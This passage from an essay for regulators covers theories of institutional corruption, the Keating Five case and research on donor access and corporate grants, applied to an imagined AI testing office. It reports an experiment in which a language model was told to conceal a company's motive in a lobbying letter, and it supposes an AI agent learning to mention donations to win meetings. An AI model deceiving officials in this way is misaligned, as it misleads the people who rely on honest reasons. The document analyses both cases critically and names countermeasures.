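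Hasen has a stronger argument about how Lessig identifies a harmful dependence. Lessig asks whether any citizen could join the funders, which amounts to asking whether citizens have an equal opportunity to be influential. Dependence and equality are separate ideas, but Lessig needs some notion of equality to reach his result in the case he cares about most.

Hasen also disputes the history. Newhouse (2014) reports in *Institutional Corruption* that Hasen reads James Madison's phrase in *Federalist 52* as a point about state governments. State legislatures chose US senators at the time, and Madison wanted the House to be independent of those legislatures. Funders and ordinary voters are both independent of state governments, so on this reading Congress still has the dependence Madison wanted. This is a strong objection to Lessig's claim about original meaning, but it matters less to a legislative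 ethics officer, who can hold that legislators should answer to voters whatever Madison meant.

The political scientist Bruce Cain doubts both Lessig's diagnosis and his remedy, with good reason in each case. Every legislator depends on people other than the voters as a whole, including party leaders, volunteers, staff and journalists. Lessig can say that only a conflicting dependence is corrupt, but then somebody has to decide which dependences conflict. Dawood describes a related difficulty for theories that treat corruption as the use of public power for private ends. Applying them requires separating public interests from private ones, and acceptable responsiveness from the corrupt kind. She concludes that this makes corruption very hard to distinguish from ordinary democratic politics.

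Lessig's remedy is to get rid of the troublesome contributions or at least spread them among more people. Yet someone who gives $50 to a campaign probably cares more about politics than someone who gives nothing, so a Congress that relied on small donations would still depend on an unusual group. Thompson adds that no public funding system with a realistic chance of passing would end the need to raise money. Laufer (2024), in *Dependence Corruption and Democracy*, notes that courts currently offer no remedy for dependence corruption, as they do for quid pro quo corruption.

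Thompson sees one clear advantage in Lessig's approach. The pattern of contributions shows whom Congress depends on, so nobody has to examine the whole democratic process first. But the approach misses influence without dependence. A legislator may not need the lobbyists she travels with, and they may never have given her a dollar, but they still get more of her time than other citizens do. A regulator who finds no improper dependence should therefore still make the other checks.

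### Who decides what an institution is for?

Pierre-Yves Néron objects that people who speak of an institution's purpose treat the institution as having a fixed essence, when its goals may change. Oskar Kurer raises a similar objection to theories that appeal to democratic procedures, asking who decides on the norms. Thompson, who reports both objections, grants that governments have many purposes and that people dispute them. He concludes that only a legitimate collective decision can settle them. If private influence has corrupted how that decision is made, the resulting purposes have no authority. He therefore regards procedures as more basic than purposes, and thinks people agree on enough procedures to make progress. In a democracy, these include a fair opportunity to take part in decisions and to hold representatives to account.

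Newhouse argues that this is circular, because Thompson had earlier written that a procedure is legitimate only if the institution needs it to protect its main purposes. Newhouse's example is an invented drug company, Profitable Pills, whose strict procedures direct all its research money to the most profitable products, such as hair-loss remedies. A heart charity sends attractive young representatives to lobby a susceptible vice-president. He lets his staff apply the procedures carelessly, and the company starts to develop heart drugs. The charity has corrupted the company if the company's purpose is to make money, but not if its purpose is to improve health, and we can't tell which purpose it has just from the fact that its procedures were broken.

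The circularity is less of a problem for someone judging a public agency. A statute usually states goals and sets out steps, such as a public comment period, so a regulator can use whichever is clearer to interpret the other.

Private bodies are harder cases, and Newhouse offers a way to deal with them. Most private organisations can change their purpose without wronging anyone. A bakery can switch from pies to cakes, or stop baking and make candlesticks. But some institutions have what Newhouse calls an obligatory purpose, one they must pursue to avoid wronging others, because they control something important that belongs to someone else. The legal term for a person or body with this kind of control is a fiduciary. A trustee manages another person's money, and Congress exercises lawmaking power that belongs to the people. Newhouse holds that only fiduciaries can be institutionally corrupt,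 and that an honest mistake about what the owner would want doesn't make them corrupt.

A standards body made up of companies can serve its own interests when it agrees on the shape of a plug, but its position changes once the law gives its work public force. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows certain official technical standards is presumed to have met the matching legal requirements. A committee that writes such a standard exercises some public power, so under Newhouse's theory it seems to owe loyalty to the public, even if every member works for a developer.

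The theory also helps identify the right institution to examine. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Volcker rule to stop insured banks from trading on their own account, and the financial industry won a series of technical exemptions. The researcher Malcolm Salter called firms that play this "rule-making game" institutionally corrupt. Newhouse disagrees, because the firms had no duty to act only for the public's purposes, however much harm they did. An AI developer that lobbies against a testing rule likewise has no such duty, so the regulator needs to find out how the lobbying affected the legislature or the agency.

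Newhouse's theory identifies whose purposes count, but the owners may not agree on what they want. Newhouse accepts that no theory can assign a specific purpose to every institution beyond dispute. An institution may also have several purposes that compete for its time, as teaching and research do at a university. If a statute requires an agency both to prevent harm from AI and to encourage AI development, the regulator should record both purposes. Some influence will count as a diversion only if safety matters much more than development, and the record should show that any such finding depends on that judgement.

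### A fault to repair or a wrong to punish

Gowder (2014), in *Institutional Corruption and the Rule of Law*, argues that people use "corruption" to mean two things. The first is disloyalty. In his example, Alice, a tax collector, discovers that Barry, who runs admissions at Yale, has lied about his income. He offers her son a place, and she hides the evidence. Alice has treated the government's power as her own property and traded it, so she deserves blame and punishment. The second is tainting, where an outside force warps someone's character, as heroin may warp an addict's. The addict needs treatment and may not be to blame.

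Gowder classes Lessig's theory as a tainting conception of corruption rather than a moral one. A court can come to depend on ideology without any judge doing wrong. The sensible response is to remove the influence and let the institution carry on.

Gowder tests Thompson's definition on briefing papers that lobbyists write for legislators, so his argument is directly relevant to the testing office. The papers help legislators do their jobs, win the lobbyists an audience, and may drown out everyone else, so Thompson's definition seems to count them as corrupt, at least in some circumstances. Gowder thinks that result is strained. The papers may lead to worse policy and give special interests an unfair advantage, but the legislators remain loyal to the public and owe the lobbyists nothing in return.

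On this view, the office's staff did nothing corrupt by accepting free briefings, though they may have let the office become dependent on them. Gowder reserves the moral charge of corruption for institutions whose rules or habits let officials trade public power as if they owned it. That charge would apply to an agency if its drafters routinely traded favorable wording for later jobs and nobody enforced the rule against it.

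Lessig's writing is less neutral than Gowder suggests. Lessig calls it a "sin" for a member of Congress to leave a corrupt system alone, and the same paper's opening definition refers to influence that "illegitimately" weakens an institution. The definition he published later in 2013 does not include "illegitimately". A regulator can avoid the argument by recording what has happened to the institution separately from who knew about it and could have acted.

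### What to record, and how it goes wrong

The record for this check can be short. For the testing office, assuming a simple statute, it might read:

- **Purpose:** to find out whether new AI models are dangerous before their developers release them, without needless cost.
- **Source:** the statute that created the office, with the relevant words quoted.
- **Whose power it uses:** the public's, which the legislature has delegated to it.
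- **Should depend on:** the statute, evidence its staff can check, and oversight by the legislature.
- **Should not depend on:** any company whose models the rule covers.
- **Disputed:** how much cost is "needless".

An entry can be too vague to be useful. If it states the purpose as "to serve the public interest", the developer and its critics will both claim to be helping, and the check won't rule anything out.

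The office's purpose can also change during the period under review. After a long campaign by developers, the legislature might amend the statute so that the office's main job is to promote the AI industry. A regulator should judge the office's later conduct by its new mandate. The regulator must also judge separately whether the campaign corrupted the legislature, based on what the legislature is for. Otherwise an advocate could avoid a finding of corruption by getting the office's purpose rewritten.

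The most common error is probably to write a preferred policy into the institution's purpose. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mocks campaign finance reformers for supposedly blaming corruption for America's lack of single-payer health care. That is unfair to Lessig, who says that dependence corruption describes how an institution is governed, not any particular tainted result. But people who care about AI safety could easily make this mistake. If they record the office's purpose as "to keep the testing rule strict", every successful argument for relaxing the rule becomes corruption by definition, including the proof that the test measures the wrong thing. A developer makes the same mistake by writing "to keep America ahead in AI".

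A regulator can catch this error by swapping the advocates. Suppose a safety charity had supplied the free briefings instead, and the rule had become stricter as a result. If the staff could check neither set of briefings, but only the developer's count as corrupting under the recorded purpose, then that purpose contains a view about how strict the rule should be. The purpose in the list above gives the same result in both cases, because an office that can't check its briefings, whoever wrote them, can't find out which models are dangerous.

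## Testing whether the influence works through the merits

Once a regulator has written down what an institution is for, she can tell which reasons are relevant to its decisions. If the required test flags harmless models as dangerous, the testing office has a reason to change its rule. A developer's gift of money to the governor who appoints the head of the office is not a reason to change the rule, though it may explain why the rule changed. In the third check, the regulator asks whether officials were persuaded by relevant reasons.

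The check rests on Thompson's principle of independence, which says that legislators should decide on the merits. His other two principles of legislative ethics are fairness, which means playing by the rules, and accountability, which means keeping the public's confidence. To meet the principle of independence, a legislator's reasons should bear on whether a policy is a good one, or on building a process that leads others to decide on the merits. Wechsler (2011), in *Ethics in Congress II*, explains that deliberation here means public discussion of the merits, as opposed to leverage behind the scenes.

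The part about process matters because legislators do more than judge policies. A legislator who dislikes the testing bill may still vote to hold a hearing on it, so that engineers can testify and her colleagues can decide on better evidence. She could not use that defence if she delayed the hearing until a donor had released its next model.

The merits test is about how an official reached a decision, not whether the decision was right. An official can weigh the relevant reasons honestly and still be wrong, or take a bribe and happen to be right.

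### Gain, advantage and the link between them

A sound argument can reach an official for a bad reason. Suppose a legislator meets only the companies that fund her campaign. Everything they tell her about the testing bill may be true and relevant, so each argument would pass the merits test, but she never hears from critics who couldn't get a meeting. Thompson therefore also examines the relationship between the official and whoever benefits, and divides it into a gain, an advantage and the link between the two.

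In institutional corruption, the gain an official receives is something she needs for her job and can use mainly there, such as campaign money or, in the testing office, technical help. She may want it for selfish reasons, but democracy relies on politicians who want to be re-elected.

The advantage is what the official provides, usually more access than action. A donor gets a better chance than other citizens to influence a decision, but may never get the decision they want. Thompson used to judge an advantage by how an official provided it. He now thinks that access may be fair and deserved on its own, and that whether it is corrupt depends on its connection to the gain.

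According to Thompson, studies have generally found no significant correlation between contributions and recorded votes, and most donors give to politicians who already agree with them. But the studies do find that large donors get more access. An ethics officer who compared AI companies' donations only with votes might find nothing and wrongly clear everyone. Donations to both sides of an issue are a better clue, since they probably mean the donor is seeking access.

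Institutional corruption differs most from bribery in the required link between the gain an official receives and the advantage the official provides. To prove bribery, a prosecutor has to show that the official knew, or should have known, that one was in exchange for the other. Under Thompson's tendency test, an investigator has to show only that the official accepted the gain and provided the advantage under conditions that tend to subvert the institution's legitimate procedures, regardless of the official's motive.

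Many cases are mixed. An official might accept both a campaign donation and a free holiday from the same company, and Thompson would call the case more or less institutional depending on the balance between the two.

### The Keating Five

Thompson's model case involves Charles Keating, who owned Lincoln Savings & Loan, a California lender. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated such lenders, wanted them to put more money into home mortgages and less into speculative investments. Keating objected because he wanted to invest Lincoln's deposits in Arizona property, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cranston, DeConcini Singled Out in S&L Case* (1989).

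On 2 April 1987, Senators Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn and John McCain met the board's chairman, Edwin Gray, for an hour in DeConcini's office. None of them brought an aide. Deseret News' *Ex-regulator says Keating 5 aimed to gut federal oversight* (1990) reported that DeConcini's own banking adviser had strongly warned him not to go. Gray said that DeConcini asked him to withdraw the investment rule. Cranston denied pressuring Gray and said that Gray had "either fabricated or misunderstood" what happened. A week later, the four senators and Senator Donald Riegle met the San Francisco regulators who were examining Lincoln.

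The senators learned in these meetings that Lincoln was under criminal investigation. Cranston and DeConcini kept helping Keating anyway until the government seized Lincoln in April 1989. Officials expected the failure to cost taxpayers about $2 billion.

Keating gave about $1.3 million to the five senators' campaigns and to groups connected with them. Cranston raised $994,000 of it, including $850,000 for voter registration groups and only $49,000 for his own campaigns. The table draws on two Los Angeles Times reports, *Memos Describe Cranston, Keating Fund-Raising Ties* (1990) and *Ethics Panel Says Cranston Broke Rules in Keating Ties* (1991).

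| When | Fund-raising | Help for Keating |
|---|---|---|
| January 1987 | Cranston's fund-raiser lists Keating among donors who "will rightfully expect some kind of resolution" of their cases | Keating's aides are due to see Cranston about the bank board |
| March–April 1987 | Keating gives $100,000 for voter registration | Cranston attends both meetings with regulators |
| September–November 1987 | The fund-raiser tells Cranston to ask for $250,000; he does, and collects it on 6 November | Six days later, Cranston calls the board's new chairman about Lincoln |
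| January–February 1988 | Keating offers more money over dinner, then gives $500,000 | Between the dinner and the gift, Cranston calls the chairman, who agrees to see Keating |
| Early 1989 | The fund-raiser asks Keating for another contribution | Cranston presses the board to approve Lincoln's sale |

The Senate Ethics Committee reprimanded Cranston in November 1991 for "improper and repugnant" conduct, because he had "substantially linked" his fund-raising and his official activities. Its resolution, which the Los Angeles Times printed in *Excerpts* (1991), also found that he had broken no law or specific Senate rule, had no corrupt intent and sought no personal financial benefit. It found the contributions legal and properly reported, and his dealings with the regulators proper when considered apart from the money.

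The committee took no further action against the others, though it concluded that DeConcini and Riegle gave an appearance of impropriety and that Glenn and McCain showed poor judgement. Common Cause, the citizens' group that brought the complaint, called this "a cop-out". Thompson's explanation for such leniency is that the less a charge looks like individual corruption, the harder legislators find it to condemn a colleague who seems to be doing what the job requires.

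Cranston's conduct matches all three parts of Thompson's analysis. The gain was political, since most of the money went to registering voters. The advantage was mainly access. The board's new chairman testified that Cranston urged a prompt decision on Lincoln without saying what it should be. The link came from how Cranston ran his office. His fund-raiser, who was not on his Senate staff, often attended policy meetings with potential donors, and Keating's side went through her when they couldn't reach the senator or his banking aide.

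Although contributions and help for constituents are each legitimate, Thompson calls the combination corrupt because it tends to give private interests influence that bypasses the procedures meant to keep decisions based on the merits. A saver worried about Lincoln's safety also had a stake in the regulators' decision, but no fund-raiser was writing memos for her.

### Did Cranston break a norm that existed?

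Cranston accepted the reprimand but denied that the Senate had any such norm. He asked his colleagues whether they could help only people who hadn't contributed, or only people who hadn't contributed recently, and how recent a contribution would have to be to rule out help.

That is a serious objection to the tendency test. Politicians raise money all the time, so a donation will fall close to almost anything they do. Senator Warren Rudman, a member of the committee, answered that it had relied on more than timing, and the memos and the fund-raiser's role support him. But the evidence did not show that the money caused the help. Senator Howell Heflin told the Senate that the committee had not found a causal connection between the $250,000 Cranston received at one meeting and his agreement there to contact a regulator. The committee still treated the episode as a sign of linkage. That would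 not be enough to convict anyone of bribery, but it seems enough for a body deciding whether to change how its members raise money.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, much as Miller does, that officials who could not reasonably have foreseen the damage are not corrupt. The entry accepts that the senators should have known, and ignorance is an especially weak defence for DeConcini because his adviser had warned him. Some recent theorists also put more weight on motive than Thompson does. For example, Mitchell (2024), in *On corrupt institutions*, argues that the motivation behind an institution's rules is what makes it corrupt.

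The merits test and the tendency test also implicate different senators. Michael Patriarca, one of the regulators at the second meeting, testified that only DeConcini had crossed the line, which he defined as trying to change the outcome of the examination, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. DeConcini Led 'Keating 5,' Regulator Says* (1990). In December 1986, DeConcini had also written to his adviser, citing press reports of Gray's possible financial and ethical problems and asking what they could do "to bring heat" on him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senator Sought to 'Bring Heat' on Keating Foe*. Gray's personal troubles had no bearing on whether the investment rule was sound, so DeConcini's plan clearly fails the merits test.

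Cranston did better on that test. Lincoln employed hundreds of Californians and held the savings of thousands more. A letter from an accountant at Arthur Young and a report by the economist Alan Greenspan also gave him grounds for concern about how the regulators were treating Lincoln. The committee accepted these reasons but reprimanded him for the link with money. A regulator who applied only one of the tests would probably have worried about the wrong senator, or at least missed one.

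In 1992 the Senate adopted Rule 43, which bars senators from basing a decision to help someone on contributions. Because the rule is about motive, a senator can always say she would have helped anyway. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Constituent Service* is more useful because it tells senators to consider facts that other people can check: the merits of the case, the donor's history of giving, how close the money is to the action, and whether the office would do the same for any constituent in a similar position.

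McCain had claimed to meet that last standard. Bethell (1989), in *When 'Service' Looks Like 'Corruption'*, quotes him comparing the intervention to "helping the little lady who didn't get her Social Security check". It seems unlikely that five senators would meet a regulator about a missing cheque, although senators' offices do help constituents recover them.

### Looking for a tendency in the records

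An ethics officer can apply the same comparison to AI companies. Suppose 30 companies ask to meet the chair of a state legislature's technology committee about the testing bill. Three of them give the committee free AI drafting tools, which the legislature's gift rules allow. All three get a meeting, and so do six of the other 27.

This looks bad, but the three suppliers may be the largest companies, with the most to say about the bill. Suppose six of the other 27 are about as large as the suppliers. If five of those six also got meetings, size probably explains the pattern. If only one did, the tools become a more likely explanation, though three suppliers are too few to prove much. The officer should then find out how the committee schedules its meetings. If the person who runs the chair's diary also manages the free tools, that person has the same kind of problem as Cranston's fund-raiser.

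The officer can do all this without determining what anyone intended, even if an AI agent requested the meetings and offered the tools. But the test requires good records, and a small legislature may not keep a list of the people it turned away.

### Four questions to ask about an argument

The merits test applies to the content of the advocacy. It becomes easier to use as a set of questions:

- Would the same argument have moved the official if it had come from someone with nothing to give or withhold?
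- Did the advocate state the reasons, so that someone else could answer them?
- Can the official, or someone she trusts, check them?
- Are they relevant to the decision this institution has to make?

The question about who made the argument is the hardest to answer, because nobody can rerun the decision. A regulator can approximate a rerun by removing the sender's name from a submission and giving it to a colleague who had no part in the case. Thompson mentions research on "blinding", or withholding certain information from decision makers to reduce bias in law, medicine and politics. If the colleague finds the argument weak but the official found it overwhelming, something other than the argument may have persuaded the official.

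Blinding can also remove information the official ought to have. A nurse's report that a medical AI system missed three strokes on her ward deserves attention partly because she was there. The comparison should therefore keep the advocate's knowledge the same and change only her power to reward or punish. Here, a regulator would imagine a nurse with the same experience and no political connections.

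Stated reasons are especially hard to trust in AI-driven advocacy, because an agent can write a different message for each recipient. It might tell one legislator that the testing rule will bankrupt small companies and another that the rule is so weak that companies will ignore it. Both reasons are relevant and could persuade, but they can hardly both be true, and neither legislator will notice unless they compare messages. Such contradictions are easier to catch if an office publishes every submission it receives.

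An AI agent can produce a 60-page briefing with 200 citations in minutes, but a staff member who spends ten minutes on each citation needs more than 33 hours to check them all. She can check a random sample of 20 in under three and a half hours, and if four of those are wrong, she should send the whole briefing back. If the office accepts an argument that nobody had time to check, it does so on trust, even if the argument is a good one.

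To judge relevance, a regulator can go back to the purpose already on record for the institution.

### An early AI lobbyist, and its hidden motive

An experiment from the early days of chatbots is a useful test of these questions. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, a summary of a bill in the US Congress and a company's description of its business. The model had to decide whether the bill was relevant to the company, explain its answer and rate its confidence. If it answered yes, it drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes.

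Nay tested the relevance judgements on 485 pairs of bills and companies. Most pairs were irrelevant, so a program that always answered no would have been right 70.9 per cent of the time. The model was right 75.1 per cent of the time, or about 20 more correct answers. Its immediate predecessor, text-davinci-002, was right only 52.2 per cent of the time. The newer model rated its confidence above 90 on 433 of the 485 pairs, and it was right on 79 per cent of those. Nay did not test whether the letters would persuade anyone, and the model has long been obsolete.

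The letters are more relevant here than the scores. In one example, the model was prompted to write a very persuasive letter for Alkermes, a drug company, that would make a bill better for the company. The bill would require the government to negotiate the prices of medicines for older Americans. The letter enthusiastically supported the price negotiations and included a vague request for "additional incentives" for companies to take part. Nay judged that this did not serve the company properly.

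Nay then added instructions reminding the model that the company wanted higher profits and generally did not want regulation, and asking for substantial changes that would help the company. The instructions also told the model not to admit that the aim was to improve the bill for the company, and to claim "broader reasons" instead. The new letter still praised the bill, but asked negotiators to consider the cost of researching, making and marketing a drug, and of helping patients who can't afford it. Nay thought this was much closer to what a company's lobbyist would write.

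The added prompt shows a bad motive, or at least an instruction to deceive, but the reasons in the letter are a separate matter. Research costs are relevant to drug prices because a price that never covers them could mean fewer new drugs, and a health economist with no stake in Alkermes might make the same point. The reason is clear enough for an opponent to answer, but the letter gives no figures, so the sponsor could not check whether negotiated prices would fall too low. The earlier letter does worse on the merits test, despite its more innocent prompt, because nobody could tell what "additional incentives" meant.

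Someone can have a bad motive without giving a bad reason, and vice versa. A developer may want a weaker testing rule purely for profit and still prove that the test is faulty. A safety campaigner may sincerely want to protect the public yet rely on a study that doesn't support her claim. The merits test should favour the developer here. Thompson cites research in which industry funding lowered physicians' opinion of published studies. Such caution is sensible if it makes them read the methods more closely, but it is a mistake to dismiss a well-run trial because of who paid for it.

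Hiding the motive still does some harm. Officials have little time, so they use an advocate's interests to decide how carefully to check her claims. The sponsor could have guessed Alkermes's interest because the letter came from its general counsel. She would have had less warning if the company's model had written on behalf of a patients' charity. A regulator who finds an instruction like Nay's in a lobbying system should record the deception as a fault and separately judge the reasons the system gives for its position.

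### Bargains, constituents and party loyalty

Much of democratic politics seems to fail the merits test. Suppose three legislators vote on the testing bill. One supports it because a colleague has promised to vote for her bill on flood defences. Another opposes it because an AI company employs 3,000 people in his district. The third thinks it is a poor bill but votes with her party. Few people would call any of them corrupt, yet none was persuaded by an argument about whether testing works.

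Some of this fits Thompson's principle. Job losses are a drawback of the policy, and a legislator is supposed to speak for the people who would lose their jobs. McCain similarly said he met Gray because Keating's company was a large employer in Arizona. Party loyalty can count as a reason about process, because voters can hold a party responsible for its programme only if its members mostly vote together. The bargain over flood defences is harder to fit to the principle because it has nothing to do with AI testing. Its defenders can say that trading votes lets each district get what it needs most, and that legislators trade only power that voters have given them and can take back.

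Pluralists object to the principle itself. They see democracy as competition and bargaining among organised groups, and policy as whatever settlement those groups reach. On this view, a legislator who responds to a powerful group is doing her job, and there may be no "merits" apart from what the groups want. The election law scholar Daniel Lowenstein, writing about political bribery in the 1980s, argued that no one can say which political exchanges are corrupt without some theory of how politics should work. If so, the merits test depends on a particular theory, deliberative democracy, which holds that officials and citizens should give one another reasons for their decisions.

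Thompson concedes that aspects of his earlier work suit deliberative theories better than other theories, and that the work would apply less widely than he intended unless it could accommodate them too. But he replies that the 2018 framework is "modular". It refers to an institution's legitimate procedures, and users can take their account of those procedures from whichever theory of democracy they hold.

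The Keating case suggests that a pluralist can, at least sometimes, condemn an arrangement without appealing to the merits. She wouldn't mind that Keating pursued his own interests or that senators listened to him. But groups can compete fairly only if they know what their rivals are doing. Cranston pointed out to Keating in a letter that gifts to the voter registration groups were unlimited and exempt from federal election reporting. Lincoln's depositors could hardly organise against influence they didn't know about. A pluralist could also say that groups should bargain over legislation, not over the examination of a single lender.

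Other cases count as corrupt under some theories but not others. The political scientists Bo Rothstein and Aiysha Varraich worry that a broad concept of institutional corruption would include a union movement funding a party that then passes laws to help unions recruit. Thompson answers that the exchange isn't corrupt if it supports the democratic process, or at least doesn't damage it. He adds that a legislature could still ban some versions, such as gifts from a secret union fund that members never approved, or from a company's treasury without its shareholders' consent. He thinks citizens and their representatives have to decide where to draw the line, because there isn't one for theorists to discover.

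But a framework that works with any theory of democracy can't settle a case in which the theories disagree, and an AI company might lobby the same legislature that has to draw the line between lawful persuasion and corruption. The philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti offer an alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count an official's conduct as corrupt if she uses the powers of her office to pursue an agenda whose rationale doesn't fit the mandate that gave her those powers. Trading votes and staying loyal to a party could pass this test, since voters know that legislators do both. But the test again depends on the official's rationale, which an investigator may find as hard to establish as a motive.

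The pluralist objection is strongest for legislatures. An ethics officer there should record which theory of democracy a finding relies on, and be more confident if the conduct fails under both a deliberative and a pluralist theory. The objection is much weaker for the testing office, because its statute requires it to find out which models are dangerous, and interest groups cannot settle that question by bargaining.

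## Finding out whether the institution has come to depend on the advocate

An advocate can pass the merits test with every briefing and still leave an office unable to work without its help, as the developer did with the testing office. The merits test is applied to one argument at a time, so it can't detect this dependence. For the fourth check, a regulator looks at the whole relationship and works out what the institution would lose if the advocate stopped helping.

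To succeed, legislators need electoral support (including campaign money) and information relevant to policy, according to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*. AI adds a third thing an institution can rely on, the software tools it uses to do its own work. Reliance on each of the three leaves different evidence.

| What the institution relies on | Example | Evidence of reliance | Weak evidence |
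|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A committee chair raises most of her campaign funds from AI developers | The donors' share of her total, and changes in her conduct when gifts start or stop | A large sum with nothing to compare it with |
| Information | The testing office needs a developer's briefings to assess a model | Staff cannot check the briefings or get the same help elsewhere | Wording that matches the developer's |
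| Tools | An agency drafts its rules with a developer's AI model | Staff miss deadlines, or miss errors, when they work without the tool | A contract to use the tool |

### Whether donors get a better hearing

Donors and the politicians they fund mostly agree already, so they might meet just as often if no money changed hands. Kalla and Broockman (2016) avoided this problem by running an experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

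In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings to seek support for a bill to ban a chemical. The representatives all belonged to the same party, and none had yet co-sponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given to political campaigns agreed to attend. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into sets of three similar ones and randomly picked one from each set. CREDO's email to that office described the visitors as "local campaign donors", while its emails to the other two called them "local constituents". The requests were otherwise the same.

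| Most senior person the visitors met | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Calling the visitors donors made little difference to whether they got a meeting, and chance could easily explain the gap in the bottom row. But the donor label made a large difference to whom they met. Eight of the 64 offices that heard about donors sent the member or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127. With so few meetings, the exact ratio is unreliable, but a gap that large would appear by chance less than one time in a hundred. The emails didn't claim that the visitors had given to the legislator they were asking to meet. Kalla and Broockman expect that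 someone who hands a legislator a large cheque in person does at least as well.

The experiment does not show why the offices responded. Staff may have hoped for donations, feared that the donors would fund an opponent, or assumed that people who give money know more about policy. It also does not show that access changed any decision. Only nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, the share who did so was the same in both groups, and the House never voted on the bill.

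Access also doesn't prove dependence, since an office may prefer to please donors but still manage well without them. The experiment shows that the word "donor" gets attention, as one would expect if members need donors, but it can't show how much they need them.

By contrast, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found no evidence that donors had greater access in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, an experiment on how municipalities in five US states complied with public records requests. One possible reason is that the law requires a city to answer a records request, whereas a chief of staff can decline a meeting. If that is right, an ethics officer should look for favouritism where officials have the most discretion, such as in their meeting diaries.

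An AI agent that books meetings could find this weakness by trial and error. If it tries different wordings and keeps whichever gets a meeting with the most senior person, it may start to mention donations without anyone telling it to. A legislature can protect itself at little expense by having a clerk remove any mention of donations before a scheduler reads the request.

### Grants to the people who check the advocate

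Officials often compare a company's claims with those of charities, universities and professional bodies. That works only if these sources can disagree with the company without serious harm to themselves.

In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied comments on proposed US federal rules from 2003 to 2016. They matched the comments of large companies and of 11,002 nonprofits with tax records of grants from the companies' foundations. A nonprofit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money the year before. This comparison follows the same company and nonprofit over time, so a permanent shared interest can't explain the difference. About a tenth of the average company's comments came with a comment from a nonprofit it had recently funded.

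The two sets of comments also became more similar after a grant. When a recently funded nonprofit had commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was slightly closer to the company's own comment than to comments from other companies. Agencies that regularly name commenters were more than twice as likely to mention the company. Adding the company's lobbying spending to the analysis did not change the result.

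Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may be selling their comments, or companies may be funding groups that already agree with them so that those groups can afford to take part. Their evidence, which they call circumstantial, can't fully separate the two. Even if the second is right, an agency would be misinformed, since it would hear only from the nonprofits that a company chose to fund and might take their agreement as independent support.

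The study provides limited evidence about decisions, because an agency can discuss a company's comment at length in order to reject it. Similar language shows that the agency paid attention to the comment, but not necessarily that it agreed. The company may also have contacted officials in ways that left no record.

Individual cases show more clearly what dependence looks like. According to a New York Times report that Bertrand and colleagues cite, the Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, took $225,000 from an electricity company and filed comments copied from the company's lobbying material. State regulators cited those comments when they cut energy-efficiency goals by 90 per cent. A St Louis branch lost its grant from Peabody Coal after it criticised coal to the federal environmental agency. The company replied "We only give money to our friends" when the branch's president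 asked about the missing money.

The St Louis branch showed some independence, because it spoke out and accepted the loss. Other groups that watched this happen may have kept quiet, and a regulator would not see that in the comments they filed. The same research group had earlier estimated that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, which is 2.5 times what companies' political action committees give (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*).

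Suppose the testing office regularly consults eight outside experts, and six of them receive grants or free computing time from the developers it regulates. The office should count only two of the experts as independent until it knows that the other six could keep working without that support. This holds even if the six are right about everything and some have refused to change a word for their funders.

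### Help for people who already agree

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, model lobbying as a subsidy to legislators rather than the vote buying or persuasion that people often picture. In their model, lobbyists mostly choose legislators who share their aims and give them policy information, political intelligence and labour. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, where a funder adds money to whatever the recipient spends on a chosen purpose. The two are similar because a lobbyist's help is worth little to a legislator who puts no effort of her own into the issue.

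Suppose a legislator has 100 staff hours and supports two bills equally. One simplifies paperwork for AI developers, and the other protects patients from faulty medical AI. Without help, she gives each bill 50 hours. A developer then offers an hour of free research and drafting for every hour her staff spend on the paperwork bill. Her choices now look like this:

| How she divides her 100 hours | Work done on the paperwork bill | Work done on the patients' bill |
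|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50, no help | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| 50 and 50, with help | 100 hours | 50 hours |
| 70 and 30, with help | 140 hours | 30 hours |
| 25 and 75, with help | 50 hours | 75 hours |

The developer hopes for the outcome in the third row. An hour on the paperwork bill now achieves twice as much, so a legislator who wants to pass something this year has a reason to move staff to it. The fourth row is the best defence of the subsidy, because there the legislator uses the free help to make the same progress on the paperwork bill and spends the hours saved on patients. An ethics officer can't tell which of these happened from the existence of the help, but might be able to tell from the office's work records.

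This model is a problem for the merits test because every argument in it can be good. The legislator already wanted simpler paperwork, so nobody has misled or pressured her. She could check the developer's reasons, and someone else could answer them. Yet by the end of the year she has done far more for developers than for patients, though she cares about both equally. Lessig used the model to explain how lobbying can corrupt politics without bribes. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) reproduces a summary by the journalist Matt Yglesias. In it, legislators arrive in Washington caring about several issues, come to depend on lobbyists' help, and drift towards the parts of their agenda that wealthy interests share.

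Subsidies have benefits. Companies, unions and patients' groups all supply them, and a legislator with two assistants may be unable to write a technical bill without outside help. Banning such help would favour legislators rich enough to hire their own experts. The harm depends mostly on whether the legislator can get comparable help with her other aims. If a patients' charity had given her as many hours of help as the developer did, the balance between her two bills would have stayed the same.

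The model fits the testing office less well. A legislator may have policy aims and natural allies, but the office has a statutory job and is not supposed to have allies among the companies it tests. The main danger for the office is that free help weakens it. While the briefings keep arriving, its head sees no reason to ask for engineers, and the legislature sees no reason to fund them.

### What copied bills can show

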